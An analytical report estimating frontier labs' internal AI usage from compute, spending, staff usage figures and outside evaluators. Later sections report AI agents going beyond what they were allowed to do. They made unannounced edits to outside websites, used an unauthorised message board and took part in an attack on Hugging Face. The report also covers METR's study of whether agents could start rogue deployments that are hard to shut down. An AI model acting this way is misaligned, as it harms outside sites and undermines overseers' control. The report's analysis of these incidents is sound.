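Anthropic's 12% can't be converted into dollars or chips either. It is a share of the company's spending on compute for AI research and development, and You's estimate gives only its total spending on compute.

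Proposals from outside the labs may reinforce this selection. Charnock and colleagues name four disclosures that they think labs should make first because the benefits are large and the burden is small. These cover the worrying model behaviours a lab watches for, how its internal models differ from public ones, its safeguards, and the share of changes to training pipelines that a human expert reviews. They gave lower priority to disclosing how many internal deployments a lab has running at once. That is reasonable if the aim is to judge safety, but a lab could follow their advice completely without disclosing how much it uses its own models.

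### Are the published figures marketing?

It is fair to suspect that marketing influences what the labs publish, because OpenAI reused the 3.1 figure in a commercial piece. But marketing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the labs have also published information that makes them look bad.

OpenAI admits in its September post that agents often needed human help with longer tasks, and that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. The post also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, disclosed that safety work took only about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the July week. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists more embarrassing disclosures from the company's August risk report, including unmonitored, unrestricted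 agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour.

These cases show that labs do not publish only flattering information. They are weaker evidence about usage figures, because most of the unflattering disclosures concern safety or reliability. Almost every published figure for the amount of usage is large or rising. The main exception, the fall in OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute, appears in the post as proof that the company acts on its safety commitments. An unflattering admission can also make a document's other numbers more believable, whether or not the document is honest.

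A high figure for AI's contribution to research appeals to investors but may alarm regulators, so it also isn't obvious whether a high or a low figure makes a lab look better. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speedup below twofold. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". If Anthropic had only wanted to impress investors, it would have published that less cautious sentence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold, and METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

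## What can be inferred from chips, power and spending?

A lab can keep its token counts private, but its data centres are hard to hide, and its suppliers and investors know roughly what it spends. In a top-down estimate, the analyst uses data centre power, chip deals or reported spending to calculate the lab's total computing capacity in H100-equivalents, then subtracts the capacity that serves customers and the capacity that trained released models. The remainder includes experiments, abandoned training runs and idle chips as well as internal usage, so it is only an upper limit on internal usage.

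### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have directly disclosed its capacity over time as electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group converts these figures into numbers of chips.

OpenAI's gigawatt figure could be the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, or of the whole facility including cooling. Epoch gives the first reading a 90% chance. Under the second, it divides the figure by somewhere between 1.1 and 1.7. It also allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way and for errors in OpenAI's own number. Its median estimate for the end of 2025 is 1,950 megawatts.

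Epoch then needs to know which chips used the power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that each year's additions match the mix Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow for installation. The mix makes a big difference to the estimate. On Epoch's figures, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s. A megawatt therefore supports roughly 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 1,210 H100s. Epoch compares the chips by the peak number of 8-bit operations per second in their specifications, so these figures don't measure the work the chips actually do.

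Since most of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo sampling. A program picks a plausible value for each input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is the 90% interval. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives 103,000 for 2023 and 386,000 for 2024. OpenAI's electrical power tripled each year, but its computing capacity roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more computation per watt.

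The intervals depend on Epoch's judgement about each input, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges some guesswork. Epoch also estimated the same number from spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch estimated the rate of spending at the end of each year and divided it by the market price of a chip-hour. For 2025 this gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, within about 6% of the estimate from power. For 2024 it gives 506,000, about a third more than the power estimate. The close match for 2025 may be partly luck, and an error of a third seems more realistic for a lab that publishes less than OpenAI.

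### How good are the totals for other labs?

Epoch AI estimated the capacity of five labs in December 2025. The quality of the evidence varies a lot.

| Lab | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
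| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A leaked OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a rough guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Known data centres, mainly two in Memphis |

The Anthropic figure comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Both figures could be right if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or if it paid less per chip by renting chips designed by Amazon and Google instead of Nvidia. Epoch estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips,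 equivalent to 470,000 H100s. Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere, so a total above one million is believable.

Internal usage is harder to estimate at DeepMind and Meta's lab because each belongs to a company with many other uses for its chips. An outsider has to guess the lab's share of those chips before estimating how the lab divides them. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's work and models take about 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% of Google's total. For Meta, Epoch calls its own estimate of the split between the AI lab and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements "vibe-sy".

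Chip and cloud deals can mislead too, because companies announce them long before the chips run. Meta signed a $14.2 billion contract with the cloud provider CoreWeave, which averages about $2.3 billion a year through 2031. But in early 2026, CoreWeave reported only two customers that each accounted for more than 10% of its $2 billion in quarterly revenue, and Epoch is nearly certain these were Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore spending at most $800 million a year there, around a third of the contract's yearly average.

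### The subtraction for OpenAI in 2024

The best-documented example of the subtraction is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated the company's spending from press reports on documents that investors received that September. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. The documents also listed $1 billion for research compute, but this was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion. The total is then $6.8 billion, of which $5 billion went to research and development.

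Epoch next estimated the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. The largest was probably GPT-4.5's, which Epoch thinks took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run with 70,000 chips for 125 days at $2 an hour would cost $420 million. All the final runs together cost about $0.5 billion, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

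| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total | about $7 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.8 billion |
| Final training runs | about $0.5 billion |
| Everything else | about $4.5 billion |

Internal usage could therefore have taken anywhere from almost none of OpenAI's compute to about 64% of it ($4.5 billion out of $7 billion, or 66% with the unrounded total). The true share was surely well below the top of this range. Denain and Wu list the main things labs spend such money on: experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, tests of ideas before a final run, and models that labs never release. Coding agents barely existed in 2024, so staff can't have used much compute on them. Synthetic data also counts as internal usage, but OpenAI could have spent a few million dollars on it or a billion, and the $4.5 billion total would be the same.

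The ceiling doesn't change much under other reasonable assumptions. If OpenAI was spreading its research compute over three years instead of two, the ceiling rises to 71%. If the $1 billion was the whole cost, the ceiling falls to 60%. Using the high end of every range for GPT-4.5 raises the cost of that run to about $1.2 billion and lowers the ceiling to 56%. In each case, OpenAI could have spent most of its compute on running its own models, but probably didn't.

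This ceiling can miss internal usage in two ways. One is through reinforcement learning. A model's attempts at tasks during this training are internal usage, but subtracting the final training runs also removes any attempts made in them. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch estimated that the training added to the base model took 1% to 30% as much compute as the base model, so the amount missed in 2024 was probably small. It could be much larger for recent models. A strict ceiling would include the final runs and be about 74%.

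The other gap is that OpenAI may have counted some staff use of ChatGPT in the $1.8 billion for inference. It can't have been much, because the company's revenue of about $3.7 billion leaves a margin of about 50%, which looks normal.

Two activities with the same share of spending could also involve quite different amounts of computation. Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them.

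### Later years and other labs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research and development compute in 2025, half of its total compute spending, and the other half on serving customers. An Epoch AI article written before the final accounts had projected about $9 billion. Half of OpenAI's chips at the end of the year would be roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. If final training runs used a tenth of that half, as in 2024, internal usage could have taken at most about 45% of the total, or some 800,000 H100-equivalents. This assumes that the full-year split also held in December, when OpenAI had far more chips than in January.

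The ceiling rose from $4.5 billion to a little over $7 billion because OpenAI bought more compute, but it fell from about 64% to 45% of all compute because customers used a larger share. Neither change is much evidence of how heavily OpenAI used its own models.

Figures from the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai show this weakness more clearly. Both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research and development compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's, so OpenAI's low share in 2024 was not unique. Epoch AI found that Z.ai spent $183 million on research and development compute in the first half of 2025 and only $9 million on inference. Applying the 12.3% to those figures gives a ceiling of about 84%, well above OpenAI's. Z.ai's ceiling is high because it had few customers to serve, but it may have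 used its own models very little.

The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025 and had a gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. Epoch took the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference for customers. The two costs total $6.8 billion, 60% of which went to research and development. There is no comparable estimate for Anthropic's final training runs. If they took a tenth of the $4.1 billion, internal usage could account for at most about 54% of the total.

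Epoch calls these Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative" because outsiders could not see exactly what the reported margin covered. If the true margin was 50%, inference cost $2.25 billion, and the ceiling rises to 58%. The $6.8 billion matches what The Information reported for Anthropic's cloud spending that year, but this is weak confirmation because both numbers come from the same outlet.

Comparing the two labs' percentages is risky because their totals cover different things. Anthropic's total includes the computing behind Claude sales on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, which Anthropic pays for. When Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, OpenAI did not pay for the computing, so its total leaves that out. Epoch thinks the missing computing could be as much as a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding that much would lower OpenAI's 2025 ceiling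 from 45% to 36%.

All of these estimates also stop at the end of 2025, while nearly all the labs' published usage figures date from 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that spending again goes to research and development, the ceiling for the year will be over $20 billion.

### Why the accounts don't show internal inference

A lab has to match a cost to the revenue it earns when a customer uses a model, but an employee's use brings in no revenue and only adds to the chip-hours the lab pays for. Companies usually sort costs by purpose, so the computing for a researcher's agent would normally go under research and development, along with training runs and failed experiments. The computing for an agent that drafts contracts for the legal department might go under administration. Both categories also include costs other than running models.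 Even the boundary between "training" and "research" in OpenAI's 2024 figures is unknown, so Epoch AI added the two together.

Supplier bills can't be used to isolate a lab's use of its own models either. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises OpenAI's audited results for 2025, which became public through press reports. They show $34 billion of costs, close to half of it paid to Microsoft. The Microsoft payments are in line with the $16.3 billion that Epoch uses for OpenAI's cloud spending, though some may not have been for computing. Microsoft charges the same for an hour of chip use whether the chip is answering a customer, training a model or running an engineer's agent.

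Anthropic's filing for its share sale gives outsiders much better totals than they had before. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) calculates from the filing that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts the ratio at 58 cents in the third quarter. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, from an amended version of the filing. Together, these figures imply that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, which agrees with You's figure of nearly $10 billion.

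These totals allow a rough inference about spending on compute that doesn't serve customers. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) gives second-quarter revenue as $11.6 billion, so compute cost about $5.6 billion. That was $4.3 billion more than in the previous quarter, while revenue rose by $5.4 billion. The whole compute bill was 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter, so serving customers can't have cost more than that. If the cost of serving customers per dollar of revenue stayed the same, the new revenue explains at most $2.6 billion of the increase, and at least $1.7 billion must have gone elsewhere. Some of that could be internal usage, but it could equally be a large training run or chips that Anthropic had started paying for before it needed them. Price cuts would also raise the cost of serving customers per dollar of revenue and shrink the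 $1.7 billion.

The filing replaces a competitor's guess and some press leaks with Anthropic's own total, but these figures don't separate internal inference from everything else. Knowing which heading Anthropic puts internal inference under would show whether the subtraction removes it by mistake. It wouldn't show the amount, because each likely heading also includes other costs.

### What would narrow the range

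Better chip counts would do little to narrow estimates of internal usage. If OpenAI confirmed that it had exactly 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, its internal usage could still be anything from almost zero to about 800,000 of them. The total is uncertain by perhaps a third in either direction, while the internal share could be almost anything below the ceiling.

The ceiling would be firmer if OpenAI said over how many years it spreads the cost of research compute, and if both labs said whether their inference costs include use by their own staff. Denain and Wu describe share-sale documents as their best source on compute spending so far, and Parekh expects OpenAI's share sale in 2027. But MiniMax's and Z.ai's documents, which gave research and development compute separately from inference, did not identify internal inference, and OpenAI's may well omit it too.

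The most useful addition would be a split of research and development compute between training models and running them. Anthropic came close to this when it reported that AI-driven work used 12% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. If research and development used between 30% and 60% of Anthropic's compute that week, the AI-driven part used about 4% to 7% of the total. At the third quarter's average rate of spending, that would cost roughly $27 million to $55 million a week.

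That is a far narrower range than zero to 54%, though it doesn't cover all internal usage. The 12% may include experiments that agents started as well as running the agents themselves, and it probably excludes lawyers' and sales staff's use of Claude. Anthropic's use of models had also grown quickly by then, so the figure can't be applied to 2025. A similar percentage from OpenAI, with a definition of what it includes, would narrow the estimate more than additional satellite photographs of data centres would.

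Data on chips and spending also can't establish a minimum above zero for internal use, because a lab could in principle spend its whole research budget on experiments. That minimum has to come from evidence that people and agents used the models, such as daily usage per researcher multiplied by the number of researchers.

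## What can be inferred from usage per employee and from traces outside the lab?

A bottom-up estimate multiplies usage per person or agent by the number of people or agents. For OpenAI's research staff, it gives at least $0.94 million a day at API prices for every thousand people. It gives no maximum, because OpenAI hasn't said how much its heaviest users consume. Agents have also left traces on outside websites, and the staff figures probably left out some of those agents.

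### The least that OpenAI's researchers could be using

In mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 a day and the member at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. If the organisation has N people, the 0.4N between the median and the 90th percentile used at least $240N a day in total, and the 0.1N above the 90th percentile used at least $700N. The lower half may have used nothing, so the whole organisation used at least $940N a day.

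OpenAI has not published N. The table assumes 1,000 people.

| Group | People | Least they could use per day | Most they could use per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 500 | $0 | $0.3 million |
| Median to 90th percentile | 400 | $0.24 million | $2.8 million |
| Top tenth | 100 | $0.7 million | No limit |
| Total | 1,000 | $0.94 million | No limit |

The top tenth accounts for about three quarters of the minimum. But the range is wide even without them, since the other 900 people could be using between $0.24 million and $3.1 million.

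The total is proportional to N, so 500 people would give $0.47 million and 2,000 would give $1.88 million. N has to include the managers and infrastructure engineers whom OpenAI counts as researchers. Counting only research scientists would make the total too low.

Treating the median as an average is another easy mistake. dev.ua's *OpenAI revealed how much its researchers spend on programming AI agents* describes the $600 median as what the average researcher spends. Multiplying that by 1,000 people gives $0.6 million a day, which is less than the smallest total consistent with OpenAI's percentiles.

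OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much inference compute as the work it covers, though this varies widely between workloads, according to The Rundown AI. If monitors cover all of the researchers' agents and the researchers' figures exclude monitoring, the minimum cost rises to about $1.1 million.

### How heavy the heaviest users could be

A single account can use hundreds of billions of tokens in a month. Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw and joined OpenAI in February 2026, later posted a screenshot of a $1,305,088.81 bill for 30 days of OpenAI's API, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. The bill, which OpenAI paid, covered 603 billion tokens that about 100 Codex agents used in 7.6 million requests while working on OpenClaw.

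The bill comes to $43,500 a day, about six times OpenAI's 90th percentile in August. Three people oversaw the agents, so that is about $14,500 per person. Each request averaged about 79,000 tokens, most of which were probably input.

The price depended heavily on a setting called Fast Mode, which costs more per token. Steinberger said that turning it off would have cut the bill to about $300,000. The 603 billion tokens cost $2.16 per million as billed, and would have cost about $0.50 per million without Fast Mode. At those prices, the minimum of $0.94 million a day would buy about 430 billion or 1.9 trillion tokens. OpenAI did not say in September how much of its researchers' usage ran in Fast Mode. Most of Steinberger's tokens also came from GPT-5.5, an older model than the ones researchers had by August, so both prices may be poor estimates for the researchers' usage.

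A few accounts as large as Steinberger's would raise the total a lot. If ten of the hundred people in the top tenth used $43,500 a day instead of $7,000, the minimum would rise by $365,000, or 39%. If all hundred did, the minimum would reach about $4.6 million. His usage may not be in OpenAI's figures for researchers, since it went through the API and OpenAI's metrics don't cover every tool.

Other internal OpenAI data point to a small group of very heavy users. In June 2026, the median OpenAI worker ran agents for 2.5 hours a day and the worker at the 99th percentile for 71 hours, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a summary of a study by OpenAI and three business schools. OpenAI itself puts the 99th percentile at over 60 hours. Even 71 hours a day equals only about three agents running nonstop, while a hundred would run for 2,400 hours, about 34 times as long.

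*The Shift to Agentic AI* also reports that OpenAI's workers generate 99.8% of their output tokens on Codex rather than ChatGPT. OpenAI puts the average worker's share at just over 85%. Both figures can be true if the 99.8% is calculated from all workers' tokens combined, because the heaviest Codex users would then account for most of the total.

One way to estimate the missing tenth is to assume that usage is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each person's usage follows a bell curve, as the logarithm of income roughly does. OpenAI's two percentiles determine the rest of the curve. Average usage would be about $3,800 a day per researcher, or $3.8 million for 1,000 people. One researcher in a hundred would use more than about $52,000 a day, and those ten people would account for a third of the total. Steinberger's account would rank just inside the top 2%, so the curve isn't absurd.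 But two points can't show whether usage has this shape, and the top of the curve, which accounts for most of the total, is extrapolated.

OpenAI published newer figures on November 18 in a second post on research acceleration, subtitled "The jagged frontier". Citing that post, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers now use up to $23,000 a day. If $23,000 is the new 90th percentile, the top tenth of a 1,000-person organisation would use at least $2.3 million a day, more than twice the August minimum for the whole organisation. If $23,000 is instead the most that any researcher uses, it would be the missing maximum, but that is hard to reconcile with Steinberger's bill unless OpenAI doesn't count Steinberger as a researcher.

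### What the running time adds

One advantage of OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday over the percentiles is that it includes the top tenth, because it is based on the total running time of the whole research organisation.

At eight hours each, 3.1 agent-workdays make 24.8 hours, or about one agent running round the clock for each researcher on each working day. Averaged over a seven-day week, the figure is closer to three quarters of an agent. An organisation of 1,000 people would have roughly 740 to 1,030 agents running at a typical moment.

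Converting agent-hours into dollars requires an hourly price, and the published examples vary. The percentiles imply at least $38 an hour ($940 divided by 24.8). Steinberger's agents cost about $18 an hour in Fast Mode, or $4 without it, if all hundred ran continuously. The lognormal average of $3,800 a day would require about $150 an hour.

That looks too high, which suggests the real total is well below $3.8 million for 1,000 people. But this conclusion is shaky, because researchers may have been using a much more expensive model than Steinberger was. OpenAI may also count the cost of subagents but not their running time, which would make each hour look more expensive than it was.

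In August, interactive agents at Anthropic ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked. If the company still had the roughly 3,000 employees it had in 2025, and each worked eight hours a day, the agents ran for 144,000 hours a day. Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models cost about $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, the agents would cost $3.2 million a day, or $16 million in a five-day week.

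The top-down estimate for AI-driven research at Anthropic was $27 million to $55 million for one week in July. The top-down and bottom-up estimates cover different things, and Anthropic has surely hired since 2025, which would raise the bottom-up figure. Still, the two methods share almost no inputs, and their results are within a factor of about three and a half of each other.

### How much of OpenAI's research compute this would take

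At the end of 2025, OpenAI's research and development used roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, that computing is worth about $43 million a day. The minimum of $0.94 million for 1,000 researchers would be 2.2% of that daily value, and the lognormal total of $3.8 million would be about 9%. The minimum's share would be 2.9% at $1.50 per H100-hour and 1.5% at $3.

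But this compares usage in August with chips in December. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year, so it would have roughly doubled between those months. Adjusting for this halves the shares to about 1% and 4%.

The true shares are probably lower still, because the usage is valued at list prices and the chips at close to cost. If OpenAI charges customers twice what the computing costs, the shares would halve, and staff's coding agents would use about 0.5% to 2% of research compute. Even if the research organisation had 3,000 people instead of 1,000, the share would be about 1.5% to 6%.

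Coding agents for research staff therefore seem to use only a small share of OpenAI's chips, though they are expensive by ordinary standards. These percentages may understate how much research compute the agents account for, because agents also start experiments, and their token counts don't include the compute used to run them. This may be part of the reason Anthropic's 12% for AI-driven work is higher.

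### Is usage doubling every month?

In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Edelman and Emberson used breakpoint fits to estimate how fast OpenAI researchers' usage, valued at API prices, was growing. Growth at a constant rate is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A breakpoint fit joins several straight lines end to end, with the joins placed at the dates that best match the data. From the slope of the last line, they estimated that usage was most recently doubling about every month.

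This method's weakness is that the last line may cover only a few weeks. In Willison's description of OpenAI's chart, the median rises to about $50 a day by April and $150 by June, levels off into July, then climbs steeply to about $600 by late August. Usage doubled about every six weeks over the whole period from April to late August, but about every two weeks from late July. A doubling time of one month lies between the two, and moving the point where the lines join by a few weeks could change it a lot.

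A short, steep rise in usage can also be a single jump rather than a trend. That would be the case if Willison is right that staff had just gained access to the future GPT-6 Astra. A better model could lead researchers to delegate more work, and a more expensive one would raise the dollar value of the same work. Once everyone had switched, usage would grow more slowly until the next model arrived.

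The timing fits Willison's guess, but other events in the same weeks complicate it. The median researcher's usage kept climbing after August 7, when OpenAI began requiring Astra to run in more secure research environments. Either the restrictions barely affected everyday coding, or Astra wasn't the main cause. Teams also had to rebuild their workflows after the July 20 shutdown of OpenAI's training containers. People often give agents this kind of engineering work, so some of the jump may have come from that rebuilding.

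The November figure gives a rough test of the monthly doubling. If the 90th percentile had doubled every month from $7,000 in mid-August, it would have reached $56,000 by mid-November. If Udinmwen's $23,000 is the same percentile, the 90th percentile instead more than tripled, doubling about every seven or eight weeks. Growth may have been faster than this if OpenAI took its measurements well before it published them.

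Monthly doubling couldn't have lasted long. It multiplies usage by about 4,000 in a year, while OpenAI's compute spending triples. If usage by 1,000 researchers started at the August minimum, its value would exceed that of all OpenAI's research compute in about eight months. Usage might keep growing quickly if OpenAI moved chips from experiments to agents, but eventually its growth would be limited by how fast the company adds chips or makes its models cheaper to run.

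### Leaked dashboards and public code

Labs have internal tools that count tokens, and a leaked, dated screenshot of one team's total could settle much of this by replacing several assumptions. No such leak from a frontier lab appears to have become public. The nearest thing is the bill that Steinberger posted openly, but it covers one unusual account.

A leaked screenshot would also need careful reading. Someone could crop or fake it, and the person most tempted to leak a number is probably someone who finds it shocking.

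Public code is a trace that anyone can inspect. OpenAI develops part of Codex in a public repository, where each proposed change carries its author's name. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors and had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each accepted change. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of the contributors' working days, up from 2% a year earlier.

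Nobody can do more than 24 hours of unassisted work in a day, so these days look like strong evidence of heavy agent use. Epoch AI treats the estimates only as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. Also, if an engineer works on several changes for a week and adds them all to the codebase on Friday, that Friday may appear to contain an impossible amount of work. This may explain some of the 2% in 2025, but it would explain the rise to 8% only if engineers had started batching their changes more.

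Usage can't be calculated from the study, because an agent may use few tokens or very many to make a large change. The study also covers one product team that builds a coding agent, and that team probably uses coding agents more than most.

### Agents on outside websites

In 2026, outsiders found OpenAI's agents on websites where the company had not announced any activity. The largest known case before September was DseWiki, a mostly dormant German-language wiki about programming. AI agents made more than 15,000 edits there over about two months, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The count came from the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers.

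The researchers attributed the edits to OpenAI mainly because of two clues. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which is weak evidence on its own because anyone can choose such a name. The activity also stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, which is harder to explain if the agents belonged to someone else. OpenAI then confirmed the incident, so the attribution was right.

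The wiki's moderators started deleting the agents' pages in June, but OpenAI acknowledged the incident only in September, after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It described the incident as similar to others it had already disclosed and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such cases.

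More sites turned up within days. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes about 30 edits on a high school chemistry wiki between May and July, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. A university's public statistics page showed tens of thousands of visits to a single news article. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported that volunteers in another group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites by searching for odd names and phrases that the wiki agents had used. Some sites probably appear on both lists.

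The evidence for these later finds is weaker. Most consisted of a handful of posts, and the volunteers couldn't tell who was running most of the agents. Matching phrases can link two groups of agents but don't show which company they belonged to, since unrelated agents built on the same model might write similarly. At the time, OpenAI had acknowledged only the wiki.

Edits and page visits are a poor measure of how much a lab uses its models, because they depend mostly on whether agents have web access and whether they do something unusual with it. One agent can make a thousand edits, while a lab running many more agents for weeks in a well-sealed environment would leave no traces on public sites.

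### How small a part of an experiment outsiders can see

The activity visible outside a lab can be a small part of the total. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, allows a comparison because investigators later saw OpenAI's records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI started a set of experiments on July 8 that launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack.

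If the experiments launched 20,000 agents, near the bottom of "tens of thousands", then 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. Even if Hugging Face had correctly identified every agent that attacked it, it would have missed at least 96 of every 100 agents launched. There is no reason to think the same proportion holds elsewhere, so multiplying the wiki's edits by 30 would not give a sensible estimate of how many agents made them.

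OpenAI disclosed this breach sooner than the wiki incident. It announced in July that its agents had got into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues published their counts on August 26, seven weeks after the experiments began.

The size of the experiment also shows that the bottom-up estimate is incomplete. If 1,000 researchers each used 3.1 agent-workdays per working day, they would use 24,800 agent-hours a day in total. Twenty thousand agents would match that in about 75 minutes. The investigators found agents that were active for days, so one set of experiments could easily have used more agent-hours than all the researchers' coding agents did that week.

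OpenAI's staff figures may leave out all of these agents, as they seem to do with other agents in training and evaluation. If OpenAI did count them, they would show up in the total running time and the top tenth but barely affect the median, because all the usage would belong to the few people who ran the experiments. The $940 per researcher is therefore best read as a minimum for staff use of coding agents, not for everything OpenAI runs.

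## What do evaluators admitted to the labs learn, and what can they publish?

In 2026, some frontier labs showed internal records to outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, received private information from four labs early in the year and spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data between August and October. METR has seen figures on how much Anthropic uses AI, but nearly all of its main published results concern how much AI speeds up research.

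### The February survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR judged too small and too coarse to show much. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The survey covered 20 people, so a single answer accounted for five percentage points, compared with less than one point in the poll of 130 employees that Anthropic ran in March.

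METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, which could also be dangerous. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that came later, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

A redaction is the removal of non-public information from a report at a lab's request before publication. Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on evidence that readers couldn't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists this evidence: internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey, which Anthropic only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave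 this material out. A lab writing its own report can omit what it wants to keep private, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness.

### Four labs and a right to leave silently

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether agents inside a lab could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited text the models write while reasoning. Each also shared private information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving.

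METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them hard to shut down. The amount of internal usage probably affects this risk, because a few rogue agents are easier to miss among a million others than among a hundred. But readers can't work out the number of agents from METR's conclusion.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public details that METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some of its reports for approval.

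Any company could still have left the pilot silently at any point before approving the use of its information. Four companies finished, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and left. A company with heavy, poorly monitored usage would have had the most reason to leave, so the four may look better than the industry as a whole.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that it left no note where companies removed several interesting details. That rule makes sense for a report about risk, but it means that a company could have removed its token count without readers learning that METR had seen one.

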